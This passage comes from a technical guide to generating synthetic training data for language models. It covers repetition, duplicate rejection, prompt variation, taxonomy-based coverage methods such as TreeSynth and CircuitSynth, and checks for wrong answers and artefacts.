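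This also affects the repetition figures at the start of the section, because Lingo and Chhajer used the same embedding model. Their threshold was higher, at 0.85, but some of the exam questions they counted as near-duplicates may still be different questions in the same format.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% included a river and 13.6% a weaver. Many other comparisons appeared rarely, mostly in answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons did not appear at all. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

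*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates ideas from wording more directly. It scores 18 models on a scale where 0 means that two models' answers differ as much as answers to unrelated requests, and 1 means that they are as alike as two answers from the same model. The models scored 0.905 on embeddings and 0.341 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases. They express much the same content in different words and layouts, so a second generator will probably add more variety of style than of ideas.

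Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models through their releases from 2024 to 2026. Models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures where their similarity to themselves changed significantly, but different models grew further apart on 14 of 21 measures. A second generator is therefore somewhat more useful than it was in 2024, and relying on a single one is riskier. The three most recent commercial models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 Nano, are all small. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the answers of 105 models, including larger ones such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5.

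### Showing the model what it has already written

The easiest countermeasure is to ask for many examples in one call, so that the model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context. This is probably why the lists of metaphors contained rarer ones. The numbered list in Self-Instruct does the same on a small scale. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o for as many answers as possible to simple questions with many valid answers. The first 100 answers reached 92.8% on the paper's coverage measure.

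Putting earlier output in the next prompt can also help prevent repetition. In *Iceberg*, Ding, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write programs for training a hardware-design tool. When they asked for programs on reinforcement learning, the model wrote Q-learning, a textbook algorithm, every time. They then put the earlier programs in the prompt, told the model to design something significantly different and asked it to think step by step. The model began to use policy iteration, value iteration and other methods. They don't report how much the variety increased, and they added the earlier programs and the step-by-step request together, so either could have caused the change.

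The prompt should include an explicit instruction not to repeat the earlier items. Without it, a model that sees examples tends to imitate them, which is the behavior seed expansion relies on. A pool of 50,000 examples won't fit in a prompt, and even a few hundred would make every call expensive, so a builder has to choose which ones to show. Lingo and Chhajer show the ten most recently accepted ideas and five from the most crowded parts of the pool.

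### Rejecting duplicates

Rejection needs an embedding for each new item and a comparison with every stored one. Lingo and Chhajer spent less than one cent on embeddings for 1,000 ideas. Their full method, Dynamic Context Evolution, combines rejection with a filter for obvious ideas and a prompt that changes with every batch. They also ran the parts separately on packaging ideas. In the table, "score kept" is the share of the first batch's diversity score that remained in the last batch, as in the previous section.

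| Method | Runs | Late ideas repeating early ones | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 3 | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Obviousness filter | 2 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| Obviousness filter and duplicate rejection | 3 | 0% | 22.1% |
| Duplicate rejection | 1 | 0% | 26.1% |
| Changing prompts | 1 | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| Changing prompts and duplicate rejection | 1 | 0% | 25.8% |
| Full method | 3 | 0% | 23.6% |

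Every version with duplicate rejection reached 0% repetition, including rejection alone, but this result was guaranteed because the filter and the test use the same embeddings and threshold. The filter discards any idea whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85, and the test counts late ideas whose similarity to an early one exceeds 0.85. The full method also had 0% repetition when measured with a second embedding model. This is better evidence, but by that measure the unfiltered ideas repeated only 0.8% of the time, so there was little repetition to remove.

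The diversity score doesn't show a clear difference between the methods either. The full method's lead over the plain prompt was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.50). With three pairs of runs, the two-sided test that Lingo and Chhajer used can't return a *p*-value below 0.25, so no result could have been significant. Rejection alone kept more of its score in its single run than the full method did on average, although one of the full method's runs reached 28.5%. Duplicate rejection seems to account for the measurable benefit in this experiment, and it is still unclear whether the other parts help.

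The builder loses fewer ideas at a higher threshold. With the full method, a threshold of 0.80 rejected 131 of 1,000 packaging ideas, 0.85 rejected 50 and 0.90 rejected 6. A threshold of 0.95 rejected one, and 2.5% of the late ideas repeated early ones. For maths questions, the builder should apply the threshold to solutions as well as wording, as Li and colleagues do.

Rejection also can't make the model write anything new. As the pool fills up, the filter discards a growing share of each batch while the generator keeps sampling from the same probabilities. Lingo and Chhajer tested a common workaround, pooling several independent runs and then removing the duplicates. Three runs gave them 3,010 ideas to choose from, but the pooled set kept only 21.6% of its score.

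### Asking for unlikely answers

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method in which the builder asks for several answers with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. The model writes out something like a distribution, and the builder draws from it. The method should help if a model can name unusual answers that it would almost never give as its only answer.

Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, adds little overhead, but the evidence for it is uneven. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared it with simply asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o, the first 100 answers reached 87.2% coverage with probabilities and 92.8% without. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 93.8% with probabilities and 92.4% without. The wording originally proposed for verbalized sampling, which the paper placed in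 the system prompt, reached only 77.6% with GPT-4o. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from requesting several answers together, with the probabilities adding little.

Lingo and Chhajer adapted this approach for their obviousness filter. The generator estimates how likely another language model is to produce the same idea, and the pipeline discards any idea rated 0.10 or higher. The published counts suggest this filter rejected nothing. The full method accepted 950 of 1,000 packaging ideas, and the reported duplicate rejection rate of 5.0% accounts for the other 50. The same holds for exam questions (919 accepted, 8.1% rejected as duplicates) and for Claude Haiku 4.5 (890 accepted, 11.0% rejected). With a looser limit of 0.20, the method accepted 941 packaging ideas, fewer than the 950 at 0.10, so the stricter limit doesn't seem to have removed any.

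The filter removed nothing at this setting because the prompt tells the generator to aim for ideas with a probability below 0.10, and the generator labels its ideas that way. The plain prompt set no such target, and 852 of its 1,000 ideas were rated 0.10 or higher. Any benefit must therefore come from the request for unusual ideas.

At a limit of 0.05 the filter did reject ideas, letting only 564 through. The set kept 31.4% of its score, the best result in that series, though from a single run. At that rate, a builder who wanted 1,000 ideas would have to generate almost 1,800. It is also doubtful that the ratings measure obviousness. If they did, ideas with higher ratings should lie closer to the centre of the collection, but Lingo and Chhajer found a correlation of only −0.065 between rating and distance from the centre.

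### Changing the prompt each batch

Unlike the filters, a new prompt changes the probabilities themselves. The simplest approach is to reword the prompt once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on their 15 models, including a request to avoid clichés and an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the answers more widely in embedding space. The poet prompt raised the effective number of directions in which the answers vary from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that a model could classify to about 34%. A single rewording seems to make the most common answer less frequent without adding many new ones. It also gives a builder only one new set of probabilities, so later batches will start to repeat themselves again.

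Dynamic Context Evolution rebuilds the prompt for every batch. Each prompt contains a list of ideas to avoid and one of four strategies, used in rotation. One directs the model to categories with few examples. Another lists assumptions behind recent ideas for the model to reverse, so that "the customer removes the packaging" becomes packaging that dissolves. A third has the model propose what someone from an unrelated industry, such as aerospace, would design. The last imposes an extreme constraint, such as packaging that must cost nothing to produce. The duplicate filter accepted 98.0% of the ideas written under a constraint and 97.2% of those written from another industry's perspective, compared with 90.8% of those written for categories with few examples.

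The same strategies would work for the maths dataset. The prompts could require one batch of speed questions to draw on geology or cooking, another to give the answer and ask for a missing number, and a third to include no vehicles. One method listed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) is putting random strings into the prompt, which takes even less effort but gives the model no direction.

Varying the prompt reduces the share of candidates that are discarded. On exam questions, duplicate rejection with the obviousness filter discarded 15.5% of candidates when the prompt was fixed and 8.1% when it varied. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on packaging, the share fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. Collecting 1,000 accepted exam questions would take about 1,180 candidates with the fixed prompt and 1,090 with varied ones, which saves only about five cents at Lingo and Chhajer's cost of about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates.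 The savings would matter more for long examples with worked solutions, where each candidate costs many times as much.

The better reason to change prompts is breadth, though the evidence for it is weak. In single runs, the full method produced 18 clusters of ideas and rejection alone produced 9, but cluster counts vary with the settings and from run to run. Trying the full method mostly takes the time to write a dozen strategies, so a builder can start with plain duplicate rejection and record the share of each batch that the filter discards. A rise in that share is a sign that the prompt needs changing. If the share stays high under every new prompt, the generator can produce few new ideas on that subject, and the builder needs new seeds, source documents, or a different model.

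## Finding coverage gaps and filling them

Preventing repetition makes the examples differ from each other, but it doesn't ensure that they cover the intended range. A maths dataset could contain 6,000 distinct questions and none where a pupil has to find the mistake in a worked answer. That is a coverage gap only if the builder intended to include such questions. There are four common ways to look for gaps, and each misses some of them.

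| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts per category | Named categories with too few examples | Anything the list leaves out, and narrowness inside a category |
| Sparse regions among embeddings | Subjects and wording that are rare in the data | Differences in reasoning, and regions where no reference text lies |
| Comparison with real requests | Things users ask for that the data lacks | Requests nobody has made yet, and very rare ones |
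| Weaknesses of the model being trained | Skills on which its answers are poor | Skills that the test questions don't cover |

### Counting examples per category

A taxonomy is a list of categories covering the dataset's intended range, and combining several taxonomies gives a grid. If the maths dataset has ten topics, four formats and three levels of difficulty, the grid has 120 cells, and 6,000 questions average 50 per cell. A model labels every question and a program counts the questions in each cell. The counts show which cells are empty, such as the one for hard find-the-mistake questions about speed.

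A dataset builder can also fix the number of examples per category in advance. In *M2Lingual*, Maheshwary, Yadav and colleagues (2025) drew six seed examples for each of 17 language tasks in each of 70 languages, which gave 7,140 seeds across 1,190 language-task cells. They then applied nine rewriting prompts to every seed, producing 54 new instructions per cell before filtering. A language with little text online therefore started with as many examples as a widely used one. Their source had 19 tasks, but they dropped one because their rewriting prompts already covered it and another, on events and entities, because its format was inconsistent. Every cell in their grid is full, so the counts don't show that events and entities are missing.

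*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) likewise argues that lists of personas and scenarios limit variety to what the designer anticipated. A full cell can also lack variety, since fifty questions about speed may all require dividing a distance by a time.

Very fine grids also leave many cells empty by chance. If the builder adds eight skills and five reading levels, the 120 cells become 4,800, and 6,000 questions average 1.25 per cell. Even a generator that chose cells at random with equal chances would leave about 1,375 of them (29%) empty. Counting each list separately, plus the few combinations that matter, usually works better.

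### Steering the generator towards small categories

The simplest way to fill a gap is to name it in the prompt. Lingo and Chhajer did this in every fourth batch of packaging ideas. The prompt listed the categories with the fewest accepted ideas, and at least half of the new ideas had to belong to them. Of their four prompting strategies, this one had the lowest acceptance rate, at 90.8% (23 of 250 ideas rejected), compared with 98.0% (5 of 250 rejected) for the best.

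Lingo and Chhajer expect a lower rate here because the prompt directs the model to subjects on which it may have little to offer. This can't fully explain the rate, because nearly all the rejections came from the duplicate filter, and an almost empty category should produce few duplicates. Some of the rejected ideas may have come from the half of each batch that was free to cover other subjects, but the categories themselves were also unreliable.

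The program that looked for small categories grouped ideas by the generator's labels, which were inconsistent. There were 707 labels for 950 ideas, so almost every category seemed to need more ideas. For example, a sample prompt in the paper lists "Thermal regulation" as a gap with two ideas, although "Insulation/thermal" has 12.

Their method also explores broadly at first, then uses the last 60% of batches to fill gaps. When they varied this share from none to all, the final diversity score ranged from 22.2% to 30.0% with no trend, and exploring throughout did as well as the default (27.4% against 27.1%). These are single runs, but they show no benefit from a gap-filling phase when the program counted labels this way.

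Lingo and Chhajer suggest grouping related labels before counting them, though a fixed list of categories is simpler here too. With 950 ideas in 50 categories, the average would be 19 ideas per category, so a category with only two would stand out.

### TreeSynth: a taxonomy built by a model

Writing a good list takes time, but a model can do it instead. TreeSynth, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from Self-Instruct's), builds a tree-shaped taxonomy from only a description of the domain, with no seeds.

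1. Start with a description of the whole domain, such as "GSM8K-style mathematical questions". This is the root of the tree.
2. Ask a model for ten questions that fit the description and differ as much as possible. These are the pivot samples.
3. Ask a model for the one dimension that best separates the ten, such as the type of operation, and put each question under exactly one value, such as addition or subtraction.
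4. Ask a model to complete the list of values, for example with square roots, so that they cover the whole dimension without overlapping. If there are more than ten values, a single node stands for all of them, and the program picks one at random whenever it needs one.
5. Add each value to the description to make a child node, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on every child until the tree is four levels deep. Different branches can use different dimensions.
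6. At each leaf, which is a node on the bottom level, combine all the values on the path from the root and ask for ten questions that fit them.

Four rounds of splitting with at most ten children each produce at most 10⁴ = 10,000 leaves and 100,000 questions. A full tree needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 splits, or about 3,300 model calls, plus another 10,000 calls to write the questions. Most dimensions won't have exactly ten values, and the dataset shrinks quickly when they have fewer.

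| Values per split | Leaves | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 40,960 |
| 5 | 625 | 6,250 |

Wang and colleagues report choosing 100,000 items at random from the raw output, but 100,000 is the most that a completely full tree could produce under the published settings. For the coding data, they first removed items with high word overlap. These figures are consistent only if the real trees yielded more than those settings allow, perhaps through repeated draws from the nodes that stand for long lists. A builder who copies the settings should expect a smaller dataset.

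### Are the leaves exclusive and exhaustive?

Wang and colleagues describe TreeSynth's leaves as mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that every possible question belongs to exactly one leaf. This is true of decision trees, which the design is based on, because each branch is a fixed test, such as whether a number is above 5. In TreeSynth, a language model proposes the values, and the only safeguard is a prompt asking for values that don't overlap or leave anything out.

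The example tree in the paper breaks the rule. Its first dimension is the type of operation, and in one question under addition, Peter has 19 cookies, eats 5 and then gets 8 more. Solving it takes both subtraction and addition, so it fits two branches. Another question under addition, in which Emily buys 30 stickers and gives 15 away, has the same problem. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and many mix operations, so they fit more than one branch.

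Two overlapping leaves can produce the same question. TreeSynth relies on keeping the leaves separate to prevent this, and it applied its word-overlap filter only to the coding data. The diversity results partly support this approach. When GPT-4o wrote the data, the tree's MATH-style questions had a mean similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for Evol-Instruct. When LLaMA-3.3-70B wrote it, both scored 0.15, and on GSM8K-style questions the tree scored 0.36 and a persona-based method 0.35. The advantage depends heavily on the generator, which suggests that the partition alone doesn't guarantee variety.

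The claim to be exhaustive is even weaker. Step 4 can complete the values of a dimension only if step 3 has chosen that dimension, and each path uses just four dimensions. If none of the four is about format, the path won't specify a table or a find-the-mistake question. A find-the-mistake question about adding up cookies would still belong to a leaf, but the generator writes only ten questions for that leaf, and they will be the kind it usually writes. The leaves may therefore cover the whole domain while the data covers much less.

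A builder can check for overlap and gaps between branches with little effort by asking a model to list every branch that fits each of a few hundred human-written questions, with "none of these" as a permitted answer. The share of questions that fit two or more branches measures overlap, and the share that fit none measures gaps. The first split deserves the most attention, because a missing value there removes a tenth or more of the tree.

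The tree is also useful for auditing existing data. Wang and colleagues sort each example into a leaf, discard examples at random from leaves that hold more than a set number, and generate new ones for leaves that hold fewer. On social reasoning data, this lowered the mean similarity of a repetitive set from 0.37 to 0.33, though a persona-based set barely changed (0.33 to 0.32). Because the procedure puts every example in some leaf, an example that fits none of them would be misplaced instead of revealing a gap in the tree.

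### Categories that overlap

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSynth*, object to the tree itself, because a rigid hierarchy of separate categories doesn't suit the many domains whose concepts overlap. For example, the earlier question about a train whose tickets are cheaper when it runs slowly is both a speed problem and a discount problem. In a tree, it can go under only one of these, so the count for the other is too low.

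They replace the tree with a set of yes-or-no attributes, any number of which can be true of one example. A plan is one combination of attributes. A large teacher model writes 100,000 examples with their plans. A probabilistic circuit, a kind of model that can compute exact probabilities quickly, then learns how often each combination occurs. They build the domain's rules into the circuit's structure, so that a forbidden combination, such as a male patient with a diagnosis of pregnancy, has a probability of exactly zero. They then sample plans from the circuit, and a smaller language model turns each one into text.

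This makes it possible to find a gap before generating anything, because the circuit gives the probability of any combination directly. It also makes it possible to set coverage targets. The program looks for new probabilities *P*′ that stay as close as possible to the teacher's probabilities *P*\* while giving each rare attribute *k* at least a chosen share *b*ₖ:

minimise Σ *P*′(*z*) log(*P*′(*z*) / *P*\*(*z*)), subject to *P*′(attribute *k*) ≥ *b*ₖ

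The sum runs over all plans *z*. Suppose 1% of the teacher's plans are about rowing and the target is 5%. If this is the only target, the best solution multiplies the probability of every rowing plan by 5 and of every other plan by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The mix within rowing stays the same, so if 90% of rowing plans were easy before, 90% are easy afterwards. A builder who wants a larger share of the rowing questions to be hard has to set a separate target for hard rowing plans.

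Cheng and colleagues tested the method on turning factual records into sentences (WebNLG and DART) and on logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The table shows the share of outputs that obeyed the rules and the coverage of rare combinations, both in per cent.

| Data | Valid, TreeSynth | Valid, CircuitSynth | Rare combinations, TreeSynth | Rare combinations, CircuitSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 96.8 | 100 | 35.2 | 52.1 |
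| DART | 92.4 | 100 | 25.1 | 46.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 81.2 | 100 | 18.5 | 42.5 |

A version that only imitated the teacher, without the rules or the targets, beat TreeSynth by about three points on rare combinations in each case. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the rules and targets, and little from allowing categories to overlap. The comparison also contains an error. TreeSynth's overall score on ZebraLogic is given as 81.2%, the same as its score on the hardest puzzles, but the average must be higher because it scored 91.2% on the easy puzzles and 85.6% on the medium ones.

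Even the better method misses about half of the rare combinations, and it works only where someone can write down the attributes and the rules. The size of the circuit grows with 2^k, where k measures how densely the rules link the attributes. In the domains Cheng and colleagues looked at, k was at most 4, which gives a factor of 16. At k = 20 the factor would be about a million. For a maths dataset, a builder can get much of the benefit without a circuit by giving each question several labels and setting minimum counts for the important pairs.

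### Thin regions among the embeddings

Embeddings show where data is dense or sparse without any labels. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, took 20,000 instructions from each of four datasets, reduced their embeddings to two dimensions and divided the plane into a 200 by 200 grid. They computed the entropy of the cell counts with the formula used earlier for topic labels. The last column of the table converts each entropy to an effective number of cells, assuming natural logarithms.

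| Dataset | Entropy | Effective cells |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions answered by GPT-4 | 4.366 | 79 |
| Real conversations with chatbots (LMSYS) | 4.649 | 105 |
| Magpie, made by prompting a model without any seeds | 4.978 | 145 |
| InfinityInstruct-Subject, their own dataset | 5.023 | 152 |

The grid has 40,000 cells and each sample has only 20,000 points, so at least half of the cells are empty whatever the data. An empty cell is therefore not necessarily a gap, because it may correspond to text that nobody would write. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions also distorts the distances between groups of points. A sparse region is a gap only if texts from outside the dataset fall there. This is why the method that turns neglected pretraining passages into questions, described in the section on breadth, starts from a second collection of text.

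Real conversations spread over fewer cells than either large synthetic set. People ask for many of the same things, so a wide spread doesn't prove that a dataset covers what they ask for. To check coverage, the builder has to label a sample of real requests with the dataset's categories and compare the shares. If 120 of 1,000 pupils' questions are about what went wrong in their own working, but only 10 of the dataset's 6,000 questions are, the dataset would need about 720 such questions to match the pupils' share.

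This comparison has limits too. A kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the total has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Users also stop asking for things the current system does badly, so their requests understate those needs. A rare request, such as a pupil asking for help with exam anxiety, may still be important.

### InfinityInstruct-Subject: labels and model weaknesses together

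Du and colleagues built their dataset by combining category counts with tests of the model. They began with about 7 million instructions from public datasets, and a language model labelled each one with the knowledge and skills it required. To limit the number of labels, they merged those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.91, grouped closely related ones and dropped any that occurred fewer than 100 times. That left 21,378 labels, which a model sorted into broader domains.

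Four rules then selected about 1.2 million instructions as seeds:

- Long tail: every instruction with a label that occurred fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with a label that occurred between 200 and 500 times.
- Several skills: every instruction with more than four labels.
- Hard to follow: the 50,000 instructions whose loss (the model's prediction error on the text) fell least after fine-tuning.
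- Undertrained: 200,000 instructions whose loss was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

The long-tail rule targets low coverage, and the other three mostly target difficulty. The loss rules can select mistakes along with hard examples, because a garbled question or a wrong answer also has a high loss and resists fine-tuning. Du and colleagues also measured loss on Llama-2-7B, which is older than any model they later trained on the data, so an instruction that was difficult for it may be easy for the newer models.

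A strong model rewrote the seeds using Evol-Instruct prompts to add reasoning steps, concrete detail, depth or variety. Another model call checked each rewrite for quality and similarity to its seed, and the accepted rewrites became conversations of one to four turns.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) next set aside questions with reference answers and had the fine-tuned model answer them. A stronger model compared the two sets of answers, named the abilities the fine-tuned model lacked, and wrote new questions to train them. The prompt for writing these questions, given in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, casts the stronger model as a teacher whose student is weak in a named area. The questions must vary in type and format, most must be fairly hard, and each must include any passage it refers to. The finished dataset has 1,469,391 instructions.

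If the fine-tuned model kept averaging the speeds in round-trip questions, this step would produce many varied questions about average speed. Counting topics might miss the problem, since the dataset could already contain plenty of speed questions. But the diagnosis questions came from the same distribution as the seeds, so they can't reveal a skill that is absent from the 7 million public instructions. The strong model can also only name weaknesses that it recognises. The rule that drops labels with fewer than 100 uses can hide gaps too. A builder would want to find a skill with only 99 examples among 7 million instructions, but its label is dropped before the long-tail rule runs. The other rules can still select its examples, but only if they are hard.

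The last filter removed every generated instruction with a similarity above 0.45 to any question in two popular benchmarks. This guards against leaked test questions, but such a low threshold could also remove some ordinary examples on the same subjects and create new coverage gaps.

### What a generator's own output can't reveal

Builders often judge coverage by generating more data and checking whether new categories still appear. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, puts a number on this. If *n*₁ categories occur exactly once among *N* items, then

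chance that the next item belongs to a new category ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

If 35 categories each occur exactly once in 1,000 generated questions, then 35 of those questions have a category that none of the other 999 share. The next question therefore has about a 3.5% chance of belonging to a new category.

The 3.5% describes only what this generator writes in response to this prompt, so it doesn't show that the dataset covers 96.5% of the domain. If the generator never writes find-the-mistake questions, they contribute nothing to the estimate, and a million more questions wouldn't reveal them. In an extreme case, a generator that keeps returning to the same 20 categories would soon have no category with exactly one question, so the estimate would be 0% even if pupils ask 200 kinds of question.

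The estimate also depends on the labels. With 707 labels for 950 packaging ideas, at least 464 labels must have occurred only once, or there would be more than 950 ideas. That implies a chance of at least 49% that the next idea gets a new label, though most of the novelty would come from how the ideas are named. Dropping rare labels lowers the estimate. A rule like the one Du and colleagues used removes every label that occurs only once, so the estimate is always 0%.

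A low figure is still useful because it means more calls with the same prompt will add little. A different prompt or generator changes the probabilities and may produce new categories, but the same limit applies to the new output.

### When a builder needs outside data

A builder can manage without outside data when someone can list in advance everything the dataset should cover and the generator already has the necessary knowledge. School arithmetic comes close to meeting both conditions, although the list should come from a published syllabus, not from the generator. Outside data is necessary when nobody knows the full range, as with a general assistant. It is also necessary when a category stays sparse after several prompts aimed at it, or when its examples keep turning out wrong, since both suggest that the generator lacks the knowledge. This usually happens with recent, local and specialist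 subjects.

Behaviour is harder to list than topics, and the evidence for using outside data is strongest there. Asthana and colleagues compared generated maths tutoring conversations with real ones, using features such as how often the tutor gave hints and how long the student stayed confused. They scored how much of the range found in real conversations each set covered. Held-out real conversations scored 0.96. Conversations written entirely by GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.09 and those by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00, even though the prompts included real examples and scenarios drawn from real sessions.

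They then trained a small planning model on 2,500 real conversations, with each turn labeled, for example, as a hint or a direct explanation. The planner sampled new sequences of turns in proportion to their plausibility, and a language model wrote the dialogue. Coverage rose to 0.57 and 0.59.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. Under a looser definition that left out surface features such as message length, Gemini's conversations covered 67% of the real ones and the planned conversations covered 89%. The team chose the features by hand, so the scores don't reflect any behaviour they didn't think to measure. The planner scored higher on both measures, which suggests that a few real examples in a prompt don't convey the variety of the collection they came from.

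Finding the gaps takes less outside data than filling them. A sample of 1,000 real requests is enough to compare the shares of the common categories. The same formula is more useful here because it estimates the share of future requests whose categories are missing from the sample. If 35 categories occur once, that share is about 3.5%. The builder can then decide whether to label another thousand requests, and ask experts to write seeds for the categories that the generator handles badly.

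## Errors and artefacts, and how to catch them

An example that fills a coverage gap is useful only if it is sound. Some faults are errors in a single example, such as a wrong answer, and a careful reader can find them by checking that example. Others are artefacts, which are patterns that come from the generator or the prompt and not from the task. One story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias is harmless, so a reader can find the artefact only by counting how many of the stories have such a character.

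| Fault | Example | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A round trip at 90 and 60 km/h with an average of 75 km/h | Another solver gets 72 | Compute the answer in code, or solve it a second way |
| Impossible or contradictory task | An array whose last element must point to its first | Solvers fail or disagree | Try to solve it, then read the failures |
| Skewed labels | An error-detection task with mostly grammatical sentences | One label dominates | Count labels across similar instructions |
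| Leaked prompt phrases | A question that mentions "the rewritten prompt" | Wording from the builder's own prompt | Search for the prompt's distinctive phrases |
| Refusals | "Sorry, I can't help" in reply to a harmless question | Short answers with set wording | Search for that wording and read the hits |
| Stock names and phrasings | Elias, or "a testament to" | Far higher frequency than in human text | Compare word counts with a human collection |
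| House style | Most stories open the same way | Repeated openings, lengths and layouts | Count the first four words of each text |
| Social bias | Every engineer is a man and every nurse a woman | Names and pronouns line up with roles | Tabulate them, then swap them |

Finding wrong answers and impossible tasks requires checking every example. Searches and counts over the whole dataset catch most other errors and artefacts with little effort.

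### The Self-Instruct review

In 2022, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 200 instructions from the finished Self-Instruct data, with one instance of each. One of the researchers then judged each part.

| Part | Sound |
|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output is correct and acceptable | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at carrying them out. With 200 items, the margin of error on the 54% is about 7 points. Because there was only one judge, we also can't tell how often another reader would have disagreed.

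The automatic filters checked only keywords, length and repetition, so they let faulty items through. One task asks which of six people has the highest salary, but the input gives each person five unexplained numbers, and the output is "Highest salary". Another asks for an author's attitude to part-time work without supplying a text, so the model made up a paragraph and then judged it. The reply to "What is your salary?" is Python code.

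Some artefacts also passed the review. One email rated fully valid begins "Hi [Friend]", with the placeholder left unfilled. A reader who sees one such email may accept it, but searching the dataset for words in square brackets would show how many there are.

Output from stronger generators still needs filtering. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that roughly 20% to 50% of the raw output at some stages of its pipeline was unusable before its developers tightened the filters.

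### Stacked constraints and the Loong comparison

Depth expansion adds errors of its own. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of expanding a human-vetted seed set: Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct, and few-shot prompting, which shows the generator a few seeds and asks for similar questions. For each method and domain, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote 100 questions and a program to answer each one. The team ran the programs, then had a second model, DeepSeek-R1, judge whether each question was well formed and whether its program solved it.

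On logic puzzles, 92.6% of the few-shot items passed. The judge rejected 44.8% of the Self-Instruct items, and 55.0% of the Evol-Instruct programs would not run. On advanced physics, 93.9% of the few-shot items and 82.0% of the Self-Instruct items passed. The judge rejected 29.8% of the Evol-Instruct items and another 14.0% had programs that failed, so 56.2% passed.

A crash can come from a faulty question or a faulty program, so the 55.0% can't be read as the share of bad puzzles. But adding constraints is a poor way to rewrite logic puzzles, because many of Loong's logic seeds have exactly one solution. A new constraint either already holds in that solution and changes nothing, or rules it out and makes the puzzle impossible. To make such a puzzle harder, the generator also has to add people or categories, then make sure that exactly one solution remains.

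Coding tasks can go wrong in a similar way. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the seed task is to find the next permutation of an array of numbers. One rewrite also requires a circular result, "where the last element points back to the first", but numbers in an array can't point to anything. Another rewrite of the same seed uses a linked list, where that requirement makes sense.

The evolved physics questions also stayed closest to their seeds, with an average cosine similarity above 0.90, compared with 0.77 for few-shot prompting. This is expected because Evol-Instruct rewrites one seed at a time, but it means the method with the most failures also added the least variety in physics.

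### Harder questions or broken ones

Huang and colleagues argue that the evolved questions are worth having despite the failures because they are harder, as shown by models' lower scores on them. The table gives those scores and the pass rates for physics, in per cent.

| Questions | Passed the check | GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 93.9 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
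| Self-Instruct | 82.0 | 83.0 | 87.4 |
| Evol-Instruct | 56.2 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
| Seeds | vetted by people | 71.8 | 77.4 |

Accuracy here is the share of a model's answers that match the reference answer, which the generated program produced. If the program is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. The accuracy columns follow the pass rates closely, as they would if wrong references caused most of the lost points.

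This explanation works only if the rejected questions were still in the test, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether they were. DeepSeek-R1's score of 70.3% suggests that they were. The model had approved the program for every question that passed, so it should have scored well above 70.3% on those questions alone, although approving a solution is easier than finding one.

If the rejected questions did stay in, wrong reference answers could account for the whole drop from the seeds. Programs ran for 86.0% of the evolved questions and the judge approved 56.2%, so about 65% of the available reference answers were right. A perfect solver would therefore score about 65%, which is close to what both models scored. The drop could also be partly chance, since with 100 evolved questions the margin of error on the 9.8-point gap is about 10 points.

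The evolved questions may still be harder, but this comparison can't show it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions and the reference programs, and was then tested on the same questions. A better test would use only questions with verified answers and a model that had neither written nor judged them.

Unclear wording lowers scores too. *InfoSynth* (2026) uses a model to resolve ambiguous edge cases in generated coding problems. Accuracy then rose by 5% to 15% for most of the models tested, and a manual check of 100 problems per dataset found that the core question had not changed.

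Anyone who selects questions because models disagree on them will therefore collect broken ones. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 200 questions from each round of R-Zero, the self-play system discussed earlier. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. To get questions of medium difficulty, R-Zero keeps those on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. Of the questions it kept in the fifth round, only 27.64% were valid. The lower limit removes some nonsense, but the upper limit removes the clear questions that the solver answers consistently.

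### Running the answer as code

Verification by execution means having a model write a program that computes the answer and running it. For the train with a 5-minute stop, this rules out arithmetic errors, but it can't show that the program answers the question as written. If the wording includes the stop in the 40 minutes, the same program still runs but gives the wrong answer.

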